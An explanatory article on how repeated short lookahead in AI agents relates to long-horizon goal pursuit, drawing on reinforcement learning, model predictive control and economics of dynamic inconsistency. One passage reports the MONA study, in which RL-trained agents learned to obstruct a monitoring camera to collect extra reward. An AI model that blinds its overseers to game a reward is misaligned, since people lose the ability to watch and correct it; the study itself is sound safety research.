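# Repeated short lookahead and long-horizon pursuit in AI agents

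## What separates repeated short lookahead from pursuit of a distant goal?

An AI agent observes its surroundings, chooses an action, observes the result and chooses again. Some agents plan all the way to a goal before they start. Others plan a few steps ahead, act, and then plan again, and someone who sees only their actions can easily assume they were following a long plan. Control engineers and chess programmers have dealt with this difference for decades. It now also matters for agents built from language models, which developers increasingly use for long tasks.

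A driver crossing a city to the railway station could follow the same route in three ways. The driver may plan the whole route before leaving and simply check at each junction that it still holds. The driver may instead look two or three streets ahead at each junction and take whichever street seems to lead closer, or may follow the route out of habit after years of making the trip. The routes would differ if the city closed the bridge in front of the station. A driver with a full plan who heard the news on the radio would change course at once, a driver who looks two or three streets ahead would change course only when the bridge was that close, and the habitual driver might well end up at the barrier.

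Real navigators mix these methods. Fernandez Velasco, Griesbauer and Brunec (2025), in *Expert navigators deploy rational complexity-based decision precaching for large-scale real-world planning*, studied London taxi drivers, who plan street by street over a network of more than 26,000 streets. The drivers settled the decisions at the hardest points early and filled in the rest around them. A satnav, according to University of York (2025), instead calculates every possible route until it reaches the destination. In *The dynamic nature of cognition during wayfinding*, some subjects first planned only far enough to end up facing the destination, and planned the full route afterwards. Brunyé, Gardony and colleagues (2018), in *Spatial decision dynamics during wayfinding*, found that pedestrians in a virtual city decided where to go a little before each junction. They asked for directions on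 the approach and began to turn towards their next street before reaching the junction, and this early turning increased as they came to know the city.

### States, rewards and search

A *state* is everything about the present situation that bears on what can happen next: for the driver, the car's position, the traffic and the fuel in the tank. An *action* is one of the moves open in that state, such as a left turn. A *policy* is the rule that gives an action for each state, whether the rule sits in a table, a neural network or a habit. A *reward* is a number that scores one step, and the *return* is the total of the rewards from now to the end of the task. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines the agent's goal as finding the policy π with the highest expected return,

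$$V_\pi(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} R(s_t, a_t)\right],$$

where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step t, R is the reward, and the expectation averages over chance. Many versions of the formula also multiply a reward t steps away by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ close to 1, distant rewards keep nearly their full weight. With γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts, and an agent with that objective is *myopic*: it takes no account of consequences beyond a short reach.

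A program that chooses actions by looking ahead needs a model that predicts which state follows each action. It can then simulate several actions, several more that could follow each of those, and so on. This branching set of simulated futures is a *search tree*, and the number of steps it covers is the *lookahead depth*. In two-player games, programmers count depth in plies, where one ply is one player's move. Most searches stop well before the task ends, so the program gives the last state on each branch a *leaf value*, an estimate of all the reward still to come from that state.

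For example, the left road from junction A takes 2 minutes to reach junction B, and the right road takes 5 minutes to reach junction C.

| Junction | Next street | Estimated time left at its end | Total from the junction |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 9 min | 6 min | 15 min |
| B | 4 min | 14 min | 18 min |
| C | 3 min | 8 min | 11 min |
| C | 6 min | 4 min | 10 min |

The best continuation from B takes 15 minutes and the best from C takes 10. Adding the first stretch gives 17 minutes for the left road and 15 for the right, so an agent that searches to depth two turns right. Passing the leaf estimates back through the tree to the present choice is called *value backup*.

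### Greedy steps, chained lookahead and long-horizon pursuit

A *stepwise greedy policy* picks the action with the best immediate score and simulates nothing. At junction A it turns left, because 2 minutes is less than 5; at B it takes the 4-minute street, and if the estimates hold the trip lasts 20 minutes. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, write such a policy as

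$$\pi_{\text{greedy}}(s) = \arg\max_{a}\ \hat{u}(s,a),$$

where û is whatever score the agent gives to action a in state s. They prove that the loss from this rule has no upper limit. Suppose that the score ranks action a above action b in some state. It is then enough to put a dead end behind a and a large delayed reward behind b: the greedy policy earns nothing, and the best policy earns as much as the designer of the example likes. This is a worst-case result, and it leaves open how often real tasks look like that.

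A greedy rule can do well when its score already contains information about the destination. Brunyé and colleagues describe a least-angle strategy for choosing routes, in which a walker prefers paths that deviate little from the direction of the goal. Applied one street at a time, this strategy requires no simulation. It will get a walker across most of a street grid, but it fails where the only bridge is a mile to the side.

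*Chained lookahead* means choosing each action by a fresh calculation that reaches only a few steps ahead, and repeating the calculation at the next step. With depth k, reward r and leaf value V̂, the agent at time t finds the sequence of actions that maximises

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k-1} r(s_{t+i}, a_{t+i}) + \hat{V}(s_{t+k}),$$

carries out the first action in that sequence, and drops the rest. Engineers know the procedure as *receding-horizon control*. In the account in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), a robot controller estimates the current state, solves a planning problem over the next N samples, applies only the first control, takes new measurements, shifts the window forward by one sample and solves again. The reason for throwing away most of a plan is that the prediction of where the robot will be N samples from now is likely to be a little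 wrong, and the next measurement corrects it.

*Long-horizon pursuit* is behaviour whose successive choices depend on one distant outcome and keep being adjusted to reach it through delays and disturbances. If a driver going to catch a train learns halfway that it leaves from a different station, long-horizon pursuit requires the later turns to change, even though the nearby streets are the same. A driver who goes to the old station by habit may cover a long distance, but this isn't long-horizon pursuit because the turns don't depend on catching the train.

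Repeated short lookahead is a way of choosing actions, and long-horizon pursuit is a pattern in the actions themselves, so an agent can show both. An agent that looks only three steps ahead may fully show the pattern if it estimates very accurately the value of the states where its search stops. An agent with a full written plan may still lose track of it after an hour. A useful question is therefore under what conditions an agent's short calculations produce long-horizon pursuit, and when they stop doing so.

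Researchers disagree about whether "planning" should describe an agent's behaviour or the mechanism behind it. *An investigation of model-free planning* (2019) takes what it calls a behaviourist approach, testing whether an agent behaves as a planner would. Its agent had no explicit model of its environment and ran no explicit simulation, yet it passed such tests, for instance by solving more puzzles when it got extra time to compute before its first move. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, say an agent plans only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does. They consider the benefit from extra computing time only suggestive, since learned rules of thumb might also produce it. Their stricter definition is better for telling mechanisms apart, though the behavioural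 one may be enough for predicting what an agent will do.

An agent also doesn't have to be one type throughout. *When to Plan* (2026) describes an agent that learns when to react directly and when to stop and plan. It reacted directly more than 75% of the time on a robot-arm task. In a box-pushing task, where a wrong push cannot be undone, its results suggest it learned to avoid both direct reactions and short plans in states where a mistake would be fatal.

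### Reach of calculation, reach of objective, consistency

Much confusion about "long-term" agents comes from conflating three properties: how far ahead the agent calculates, how distant the outcomes in its objective are, and how coherent its choices are over time. An agent can have a high degree of any one without the others.

A greenhouse controller might use a weather model that simulates the atmosphere ten days ahead, but score its options only by the temperature in the next hour. It would then open and shut the vents as each hour requires. Its objective extends only an hour ahead even though its calculations extend ten days, and it does not coordinate Tuesday's settings with Monday's.

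A chess engine that searches only six plies ahead still has a distant objective, the result of the game, which may lie eighty plies away. It scores the positions where its search stops as a substitute for that result. Because the search covers only a small part of the distance, the engine is prone to the horizon effect, in which it makes an error because the decisive event lies just beyond the depth searched. In its plain form, the engine also keeps no plan between moves. It can spend three moves preparing an attack on one side of the board and then switch to the other because the latest search scored that slightly higher. Its moves are coherent only to the extent that its scoring of positions happens to favour coherent moves.

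A thermostat, finally, has consistency but little else. It responds only to the current temperature and simulates nothing, yet it will keep a room at 19 degrees for years, despite open windows and cold nights.

The objective used to train an agent can differ from whatever the finished agent pursues, so the reach of each needs to be considered separately. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) compares two rules for reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by rewarding its actions. Ordinary training favours the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and expected later reward. Myopic training counts only the immediate reward, which is the same as setting γ to 0. An agent trained this way can still act well over long stretches. Language models, for example, are trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), and they produce coherent paragraphs. *MONA* also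 adds far-sightedness deliberately, by having an overseer with a longer view reward each action immediately for how useful it is likely to prove later.

*Open Problems with Myopia*, an essay on the safety of short-sighted agents, distinguishes myopic training from myopic cognition and argues that the training may produce the cognition but does not guarantee it. It also points out that any sequence of actions fits some myopic objective, even if only "do at each step what the agent did". The driver's route to the station fits such an objective as well as it fits a plan. A record of what an agent did in one set of circumstances therefore cannot show how far ahead its objective reached. Determining that requires changing the circumstances or examining the mechanism, and in practice both.

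### Language-model agents, and how to look inside a network

A *language-model agent* is a language model running in a loop with other software. In each round, the model receives text describing the task and the situation so far, and writes text containing an action, such as a command to run or a button to press. The software carries out the action and adds the result to the text for the next round. This loop does not determine how far ahead the model looks. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of such agents on long tasks, describes phone-operating agents that react only to the current screen, and a system that gives them a forecast of the next screen before they commit to a tap. Agents may not use forecasts that are available to them. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) gave agents a simulator to consult, and many seldom called it even where it would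 have helped. An agent's lookahead depth also can't be inferred from its task time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate.

The model is a neural network, so it computes by passing long lists of numbers, called activations, from layer to layer. Researchers use a few standard methods to find out what these numbers do.

A *linear probe* is a simple classifier trained to read one piece of information from a network's activations. For each possible answer, the probe computes a weighted sum of the activations, then picks the answer with the highest sum. Bush and colleagues trained probes on a network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban to predict the direction in which the network would later push a box from a given square. As a control, they trained other probes on the picture of the board alone. If these did as well, the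 original probes might be computing the answer rather than reading it from the activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the network, but not that the network uses it.

*Activation patching* tests whether a network uses the information in its activations. The researcher runs the network on one input and stores some of its activations, then runs it on a second input and replaces the corresponding activations with the stored ones. If the output moves towards what the first input produced, the copied activations carry something that causes the difference between the two outputs.

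*Ablation* means switching off a component, usually by setting its activations to zero or to their average, and observing what the network can no longer do. If performance drops, the network depended on that component in that situation. However, the drop may come from general damage unrelated to planning, and a component can matter even when performance doesn't drop, because other parts sometimes compensate for its loss.

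### Why the difference matters

How an agent chooses its actions affects the way it goes wrong. A chain of short calculations tends to fail where something important lies beyond its reach and the leaf values give no hint of it. An agent that keeps a distant outcome in view through every disturbance can fail in another way, by working steadily and competently towards the wrong outcome. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) puts a related contrast into numbers by splitting a model's error into two parts,

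$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}.$$

Bias is the tendency to make the same mistake every time, and variance is the scatter among attempts. Failures with high bias look like the consistent pursuit of a wrong objective, while failures with high variance resemble industrial accidents. The formula measures only consistency, so a model with high bias isn't necessarily looking far ahead. It may just repeat the same error, like a thermostat with a faulty sensor.

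People can often safely delegate work to an agent with short lookahead when someone can notice and undo its mistakes. Short lookahead is a poor basis for trusting an agent with irreversible steps, such as deleting records or moving money, unless those steps fall within its lookahead or a person checks them first.

The most serious concern is an agent that pursues a harmful aim over a long period and accepts short-term losses to achieve it. Farquhar and colleagues built a simple grid world in which an agent earns reward for delivering a block while a camera watches. The agent is meant to deliver one block, but it can earn more by first obstructing the camera and then delivering two. Agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning learned to do this, while agents trained with the myopic method did not. Obstructing the camera earns no reward by itself, so an agent has an incentive to do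 it only if its training credits earlier steps with later reward. Farquhar and colleagues note that their method removes only the incentive that reinforcement learning supplies, so an agent that acquired a long-range aim from another part of its training could still act on it.

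## When does short lookahead do as well as a long plan?

Suppose a driver has a table that gives the exact number of minutes to the station from every junction in the city. At each junction, the driver adds the minutes needed to drive each street to the minutes listed for the junction at its far end, then takes the street with the smallest total. The driver will follow the fastest route to the station without planning beyond the next junction.

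The *Bellman equation* puts this in general form. Write V*(s) for the highest return that any policy can get from state s. Then

$$V^*(s) = \max_a \left[ r(s,a) + \gamma V^*(s') \right],$$

where s′ is the state that follows when the agent takes action a in state s. In words, the best possible return from here is the reward for one step plus the discounted best return from wherever that step leads, for the step that makes this sum largest. Where chance affects the next state, an average over the possible next states replaces V*(s′). Bertsekas (2024), in *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, writes the equation with costs in place of rewards, and notes that a policy is optimal if its action attains the best value in every state.

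An agent that looks one step ahead and uses V* as its leaf value picks exactly such an action. Its first choice gives V*(s₀) = r₀ + γV*(s₁). Its second choice does the same for V*(s₁), and after n steps the substitutions give

$$V^*(s_0) = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} r_{n-1} + \gamma^n V^*(s_n).$$

If γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded, the last term goes to zero as n grows. The discounted rewards the agent collects therefore add up to V*(s₀), which no policy can beat. The driver can rely on a short lookahead because whoever drew up the table already did the calculation about distant streets.

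Nobody can draw up such a table for chess or most other large tasks. Agents use estimates instead, so whether short lookahead does as well as a long plan depends on how much the errors in those estimates worsen their choices.

### What an error in the leaf value costs

Let e be the largest error in the leaf value of any state. An agent that searches k steps ahead adds up k real rewards and then a leaf value with a weight of γᵏ, so it misjudges any plan by at most γᵏe. It may overrate a poor plan by that much and underrate the best plan by as much again, so one choice can cost it at most 2γᵏe. It may repeat the mistake at every later step, and the discounted sum of all these losses gives

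$$\text{loss} \le \frac{2\gamma^k e}{1-\gamma}.$$

Bertsekas gives this bound for k steps in *Topics in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), and *TD-M(PC)²* (2025), a paper on robot controllers that learn, lists the one-step case. With γ = 0.99 and e = 1, the bound is 198 for one step of lookahead, about 121 for 50 steps and about 1.3 for 500. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, no policy can earn more than 100 in total discounted reward, so the bound is uninformative at depths below 69.

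Halving e, the error in the leaf values, halves the bound. To get the same improvement from search, an agent with γ = 0.99 must look 69 steps further. If each step offers two actions, an exhaustive search must then examine 2⁶⁹ (about 6 × 10²⁰) times as many sequences. With γ = 0.9, seven extra steps are enough. With γ = 0.99, one-step lookahead could match the bound for 500 steps if e fell from 1 to about 0.007.

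The two remedies, training and search, are similar because both improve the value estimate. Bertsekas (2022) points out in *Newton's method for reinforcement learning and model predictive control* that k-step lookahead is equivalent to one-step lookahead using the old estimate after k − 1 rounds of value backup. Training improves the estimate for many states in advance, while search improves it at decision time for states near the current one.

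Strong game programs combine lookahead with a learned evaluation of positions. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, learns to evaluate positions by playing against itself. During a game, it searches ahead and applies that evaluation where the search stops. It plays far better than its network does without search, and Bertsekas considers the long lookahead the main reason such programs are strong, with the trained evaluation probably second. In backgammon, the dice multiply the branches so fast that the 1990s program TD-Gammon could search only one or two steps. Its 1996 version compensated with *rollout*, which used a simple player to play out many games from the positions under consideration and averaged the scores.

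Bertsekas warns that the bound is usually much too pessimistic when the estimate is good. In a problem with finitely many states and γ below 1, there is a smallest gap, across all states, between the value of the best action and that of the next best. Once 2γᵏe is smaller than that gap, the agent always picks a best action and loses nothing, even though the bound is still positive. Since 2γᵏe shrinks as the lookahead gets longer, a long enough lookahead is optimal in such a problem however bad the leaf values are.

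### Berries or an orchard

A small example shows how depth and leaf value interact. At each of 12 steps, an agent either gathers berries, for a reward of 1, or tends an orchard, which gives no reward until the fourth tending in a row brings a harvest worth 20. Gathering or harvesting resets the count to zero. The best policy is to tend at every step, which brings three harvests for a total of 60, while an agent that only gathers gets 12.

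With three-step lookahead and a leaf value of zero, the agent compares three berries with nothing, because no harvest can occur within three steps of a fresh start. It gathers, faces the same comparison at each step, and ends with 12. The result would be the same if the harvest yielded 20,000, which is also why Wang and colleagues could make the loss from a greedy policy as large as they liked. With four-step lookahead, the agent compares four berries with a harvest of 20. It tends, the harvest stays within its lookahead until it arrives, and the agent ends with 60.

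The agent can also keep its three-step lookahead and use a better leaf value, one that adds v for each tending step completed towards the next harvest. From a fresh start, three tending steps then score 3v and gathering three berries scores 3, with mixed plans in between. The agent gathers for ever and earns 12 if v is below 1, but tends and earns 60 if v is a little above 1. The correct value of v in a long task is 5, since a harvest of 20 takes four steps, but the agent only needs a value that ranks the actions correctly.

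The value of v also has an upper limit. Suppose the agent has tended once. Tending three more times scores 20 and resets the count to zero. Gathering one berry and then tending twice scores 1 + 2v, which is more than 20 if v is above 9.5. An agent with v above 9.5 therefore abandons the row it has begun, picks a berry and starts over, then does the same at the next opportunity.

| Lookahead | Leaf value per tending step | Behaviour | Total over 12 steps |
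|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 0 | gathers every time | 12 |
| 4 steps | 0 | tends every time | 60 |
| 3 steps | 0.9 | gathers every time | 12 |
| 3 steps | 5 | tends every time | 60 |
| 3 steps | 10 | tends and gathers by turns | 6 |
| 1 step | 10 | tends every time | 60 |

With v = 10, one-step lookahead does ten times as well as three-step lookahead. Deeper search lowers the worst-case bound, but it can make the actual result worse when the estimate is bad.

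An agent that knows the exact value of each state needs to look only one step ahead, as the Bellman equation implies. At the start, tending leads to a state worth 60. Gathering brings one berry and leaves 11 steps, enough for two harvests and three more berries, so it is worth only 44.

### Stability in receding-horizon control

Engineers came to the same design from practical problems. Optimising over a rolling window, with an estimate for the costs that come later, was part of the folklore of control engineering in the 1960s and 1970s, and the usual modern name, *model predictive control*, comes from chemical plants. *Stabilization of strictly pre-dissipative nonlinear receding horizon control by terminal costs* (2024) writes the problem as choosing controls u to minimise

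$$\sum_{i=0}^{N-1} \ell(x_i,u_i) + V^f(x_N),$$

where x is the state of the plant, ℓ is the cost of one step, and N is the length of the window. The *terminal cost* V^f is the engineers' version of a leaf value.

Engineers usually require stability first, which means that the controlled system settles at its target instead of moving ever further away. A controller with a short window can fail to achieve this. Bertsekas analyses the problem in a system with one variable, and simple numbers can illustrate it. Suppose the distance x from the target doubles at each step unless the controller applies a correction u, so that the next distance is 2x + u, and each step has a cost of x² + u². With a one-step window and no terminal cost, the controller does nothing, because a correction raises the cost of the current step and lowers only the cost of later ones. The distance therefore keeps doubling.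 With a two-step window, the controller chooses u = −x, and the distance stays the same. With a three-step window, it chooses u = −1.5x, and the distance halves at every step.

A terminal cost can achieve the same with a one-step window. With V^f = 5x², the controller chooses u ≈ −1.67x, and the distance falls to a third of its previous value at each step. The true optimal cost from distance x is about 4.24x², so this terminal cost is 18% too high, yet the controller's total cost is only 0.3% above the optimum. Bertsekas explains such results by showing that one-step lookahead is equivalent to one step of Newton's method for solving the Bellman equation. Close to the solution, each Newton step leaves an error roughly proportional to the square of the previous error.

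Not every terminal cost gives stability. A sufficient condition is that, at every state, some control makes the terminal cost fall by at least the cost of the step:

$$V^f(x) \ge \min_u \left[ \ell(x,u) + V^f(x') \right].$$

Control engineers call a function with this property a Lyapunov function. The costs of the controller's steps then add up to at most V^f(x₀), the function's value at the initial state. In the example, this total stays finite only if the distance shrinks to zero. The terminal cost 5x² meets the condition, but a terminal cost of zero does not.

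A *terminal constraint* instead requires every plan to finish in a given set of states, in the simplest case at the target itself. At the next step, the controller can always reuse the rest of its old plan and then stay at the target for one more step at no cost. Its best new plan therefore has a lower cost than the old one, by at least the cost of the step just taken. Since the planned cost can't fall below zero, the plant has to approach the target. This argument relies on an accurate model, because otherwise the rest of the old plan may not lead to the target.

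*Model Predictive Control for Constrained Linear Positive Systems on Graphs* (2026) notes that a terminal constraint generally reduces the range of starting states from which the controller works, so covering a wide range typically takes a long window. It also notes that a terminal cost makes the gap from the true optimum harder to estimate. The paper uses neither and proves stability for any window above a certain length. Fagiano and Teel (2012), in *On generalized terminal state constraints for model predictive control*, keep a terminal constraint but loosen it, which generally lets the controller start from more states for the same amount of computing.

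Stability is also a weaker property than optimality. In the example, the controller with a three-step window and no terminal cost reliably reaches the target, but its total cost is about 2% higher than necessary.

### Why a shorter horizon can be better

So far the agent's model has always predicted the next state correctly. An agent that learns its model from limited data has a second source of error, which can get worse as the agent plans further ahead.

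Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, separate two discount factors. The first, γ_eval, belongs to the task and decides how well the agent has done. The second, γ, is the one the agent plans with, and a lower γ means a shorter planning horizon, of roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps. If the agent has seen every action n times in every state, then with high probability its loss is at most

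$$\frac{\gamma_{\text{eval}}-\gamma}{(1-\gamma_{\text{eval}})(1-\gamma)}R_{\max} + \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\log\frac{2|S||A||\Pi_\gamma|}{\delta}}.$$

Here R_max is the largest reward, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. The first term is the loss from neglecting distant rewards, and it is zero when γ equals γ_eval. The second is the loss from planning with an inaccurate model. It shrinks with more data and grows quickly with γ. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the factor in front of the square root by 100.

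|Π_γ| is the number of policies that could be optimal under some model of the transitions. At γ = 0, ignoring ties, only one policy qualifies, which is to always take the highest immediate reward. The set grows as γ rises, and with 10 states and 2 actions it eventually contains at least 256 policies. With so many candidates and so little data, the planner is likely to pick a policy that looks good only because of accidents in the sample. This is overfitting, and shortening the horizon reduces it in the same way as fitting a simpler curve to a few points.

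Jiang and colleagues tested this on 1,000 random problems with 10 states and 2 actions each, with γ_eval at 0.99. The agents learned their models from 5 to 50 short runs of random actions. On average, the best γ for planning was well below 0.99, and it rose with the amount of data. Search depth showed the same pattern in RockSample, a standard planning problem with episodes of hundreds of steps, where the agent had an accurate simulator but could sample only a limited number of futures before each move. An intermediate depth, always within 20 steps, scored highest, and the best depth increased as the number of samples rose from 5,000 to 100,000.

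Newer systems with learned models show a similar pattern. *HaM-World* (2026) tested agents with already trained world models, changing only the number of steps they planned ahead. The best number was between 6 and 14 on all four control tasks. At 20 steps, three of the four agents did 9% to 86% worse than at their normal setting of 6, and planning took three to five times as much computation. These agents replan from a fresh observation at every step, so they never need to predict the twentieth step accurately.

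Short horizons are not safer in general. In the random problems of Jiang and colleagues, each action can lead to any of five of the ten states, so the effects of one choice soon fade and a short horizon loses little. In the orchard, an agent with no leaf value that searches fewer than four steps ahead loses every harvest, however poor its model is.

### How much lookahead common test problems need

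The orchard example has a long delay by design. In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) measured how much lookahead the usual reinforcement learning test problems need. They collected 155 problems without chance events from Atari games, Procgen games and simple grid worlds, and computed a full table of states, actions and rewards for each.

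One way to estimate the value of a state where lookahead stops is to take the average return of a player who acts at random from there. An agent that looks one step ahead with these estimates acts optimally in 104 of the 155 problems tested. PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, found an optimal policy within five million training steps in 80 of those 104 problems, but in only 15 of the other 51. In those 15, looking a few steps ahead with the same estimates was also enough to act optimally.

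Random play can be informative because a good first action usually improves the average result even when everything after it is random. In the orchard, an agent that tends at the first step and acts at random for the other 11 earns 12.66 on average, while one that gathers first earns 12.32. This small difference correctly favors tending, and an agent that follows these averages at every step earns the full 60. The method fails when the delay grows. If a harvest needs ten tendings in a row and yields 50, tending is still worth 5 per step. But a random player almost never completes the row, so in a long task the first tending adds only about 0.05 to the expected return, less than the berry the agent gives up by not gathering.

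Laidlaw and colleagues turn this into a measure. Their planner tries every sequence of k actions, follows each with m random playouts, and takes the first action of the best sequence. With A actions to choose from, the *effective horizon* is

$$H = \min_k \left( k + \log_A m_k \right),$$

where m_k is the number of playouts the planner needs at depth k to find an optimal policy at least half the time. The number of steps it must sample grows with A^H, whereas in the worst case a learner needs a number that grows with A^T, where T is the full length of the task. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, H is at most 10.2. The worst-case figure for that game is about 10²⁵ steps of experience, and PPO needed fewer than 1.5 million.

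Delaying rewards does not necessarily lengthen the effective horizon. If every correct action earns a point, the effective horizon is short, and it stays short if the agent receives all the points at the end, because random playouts run to the end and include them. If only one exact sequence of actions earns anything, the effective horizon is as long as the task. Across the 95 problems in which PPO found an optimal policy, bounds based on the effective horizon had a rank correlation of 0.81 with how much experience PPO needed, compared with 0.24 for the worst-case bound.

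The effective horizon describes how hard a problem is to learn, not how far ahead the trained agent looks. A network trained with PPO, for example, picks its actions directly without simulating anything. The problems also had to be small enough to tabulate, with at most 200 steps, so the two-thirds figure may well not hold for much longer tasks.

### When the chain amounts to long-range optimisation

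Repeated short lookahead does as well as a long plan when everything that should change the present choice either falls within the window or is reflected in the leaf values. In energy storage, the window can contain everything relevant. *How long is long enough?* (2024) calls a planning window a *forecast horizon* if its early decisions remain optimal whatever the prices after it ends. For instance, if today's prices make it certain that a battery should be empty at midnight, tomorrow's prices cannot change what it should do this afternoon. *Mapping High-Performance Regions in Battery Scheduling across Data Uncertainty* (2026) looks for the window length beyond which more foresight adds no profit. For decision problems in general, *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning* (Jiang, Singh and Tewari) identifies features of the rewards and transitions that limit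 how much a shallow planner can lose.

When important consequences lie beyond the lookahead window, the value estimates at the leaves of the search must account for them. These estimates can be quite inaccurate, as long as they rank the available actions correctly. Getting the ranking right is hardest when a delayed consequence is rare or new, because estimates learned from experience will barely reflect it. Searching deeper, as chess programs do in unsettled positions, then helps only if the search reaches the consequence and the model is still accurate that far ahead.

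Leaf values are also specific to one goal. A controller that keeps updating its model can cope with changes in the plant's behaviour, and Bertsekas counts this among the main benefits of replanning at every step. A change of goal is harder to handle because the old values still favour the old outcome. For example, a driver whose table lists the minutes to one station will take the fastest route there even when the train leaves from another. The driver then needs a new table, or enough lookahead to plan the route without one.

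## Why do plans made afresh at every step change?

An agent that plans afresh at every step may change its plan for a good reason, such as learning that its train leaves from another station. But it can also abandon a plan when it has learned nothing new, its goal is the same and its model of the world is correct. Economists call this *dynamic inconsistency*. The agent prefers one plan today and a different one tomorrow, even though tomorrow turns out as it expected.

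The classic analysis is *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, by the economist Strotz (1955). A person has a fixed stock of goods to consume over a period and chooses the schedule that looks best today. Strotz concluded that, in general, a person free to reconsider later would not keep to the schedule, even if every expectation came true. This is because of how people weight future pleasures. A person might value champagne on 26 September because it is their birthday, and that weight stays the same as the date approaches. But if they give it little weight only because it is months away, the weight grows as the date gets nearer, and the old schedule may no longer be best.

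### The chore that never gets done

Crawford (2014), in *Now or Later?*, gives a standard example with simple numbers. A chore, such as exercise, costs 6 when the agent does it and brings a benefit of 8 one step later. The agent gives full weight to the present step and a weight of one half to every later step. It has three options:

- Doing the chore now scores −6 + ½ × 8 = −2.
- Doing it at the next step scores ½ × (−6 + 8) = +1.
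- Never doing it scores 0.

The agent therefore plans to do the chore at the next step. When that step arrives, the effort is no longer in the future and counts in full, so the three scores are again −2, +1 and 0. The agent postpones the chore again and will keep doing so forever, always planning to do it one step later. Strotz called this the "mañana effect".

People show the same kind of reversal. Crawford reports an experiment by Read, Loewenstein and Kalyanaraman in which subjects chose films to watch. When they chose for the same evening, 66% picked a lowbrow film, but only 37% did so for the following Tuesday and 29% for the Tuesday after that.

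Strotz also found that the only weights that avoid the problem are those that fall by a constant factor per step, as $\gamma^t$ does. Only these keep the relative importance of any two future dates the same as the dates come closer. The table shows how much an agent cares about step 2 relative to step 3, first at step 1 and then at step 2.

| Weights on the present and later steps | Step 2 : step 3, judged at step 1 | Step 2 : step 3, judged at step 2 |
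|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.9, 0.81, … (γ = 0.9) | 0.9 : 0.81 | 1 : 0.9 |
| 1, ½, ½, … (the chore) | ½ : ½ | 1 : ½ |
| 1, 1, 0, … (a two-step window) | 1 : 0 | 1 : 1 |

Only the first row has the same ratio in both columns. The agent in the last row gives equal weight to everything within two steps and ignores the rest, so it does not discount in the usual sense. Short lookahead with a leaf value of zero does the same.

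### A moving window has the same effect

Suppose an agent can collect a prize once, at any step. The prize is worth 1/2 at step 1, 2/3 at step 2, 3/4 at step 3 and so on, rising towards 1. The agent considers only the current step and the next one. At step 1 it compares 1/2 with 2/3 and plans to collect at step 2. At step 2 it compares 2/3 with 3/4 and decides to wait again. The same thing happens at every later step, so it never collects the prize. *Time Consistent Discounting* (2011) describes an agent of this kind.

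An agent that plans with γ = 0.9, by contrast, keeps to its plan. Viewed from step 1, collecting at steps 1 to 4 is worth 0.5, 0.6, 0.608 and 0.583 respectively, so the agent plans to collect at step 3. At step 3, collecting is worth 0.75 and waiting one more step is worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so it collects. An agent with a fixed end date also keeps to its plan. If it counts all rewards up to step 10 and none after, it plans from the start to collect at step 10 and does so.

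A short window therefore causes reversals when the agent treats the edge of the window as the end of the task. With exact leaf values for the γ = 0.9 task, an agent with a two-step window would also collect at step 3 because, by the Bellman equation, the rest of an optimal plan is still optimal one step later. The constant replanning of receding-horizon control does no harm when the leaf values are good.

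Weights that allow reversals do not always produce them. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) tested a simulated planning agent that could stay with a small instant reward or leave to collect a larger delayed one. With hyperbolic discounting, in which the weight falls steeply at first and then more slowly, the agent was consistent at every setting tested except one, where it planned at each step to stay one step longer and then leave, and so never left. With a constant γ below 1, it was always consistent. A third rule made the agent more patient as it aged, so it took the instant reward early on and the delayed one later, but it never acted against its own earlier plan.

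A consistent agent can also fail. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* points out that an agent with a constant γ never reverses its plans, but that for every such agent there is a task that needs a longer horizon than the agent has. With γ = 0, the agent in the orchard example would pick berries at every step and never change its plan.

### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

An agent whose preferences shift in this way can respond in three ways. Lotito's *Resolute Choice in interaction* traces them through the work of Strotz, the economist Peter Hammond and the philosopher Edward McClennen. A *naive* agent picks the plan that looks best now and ignores its later preferences. (Lotito calls this agent "myopic", though it may look very far ahead.) A *sophisticated* agent predicts what it will choose later and picks the best plan among those it will actually follow. A *resolute*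 agent picks the plan that looks best at the start and carries it out, even at steps where it would prefer something else.

In the chore example, the naive agent never does the chore but always expects to. The sophisticated agent never does it either, because doing it immediately always scores −2 and waiting never scores below 0. Because it foresees this, it would give up as much as 1 now for a device that forced it to do the chore at the next step. Strotz called this *precommitment* and gave savings clubs as an example. The naive agent sees no need for such a device. The resolute agent plans at step 1 to do the chore at step 2 and does it despite the score of −2, giving up 6 to gain 8.

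Naive, sophisticated and resolute agents act differently in Hammond's case of the potential addict. At first, the agent would most like to try a drug and then stop, followed by never starting, and then by becoming addicted. After trying the drug, it prefers to continue. The naive agent starts and becomes addicted, the sophisticated agent never starts, and the resolute agent tries the drug and stops.

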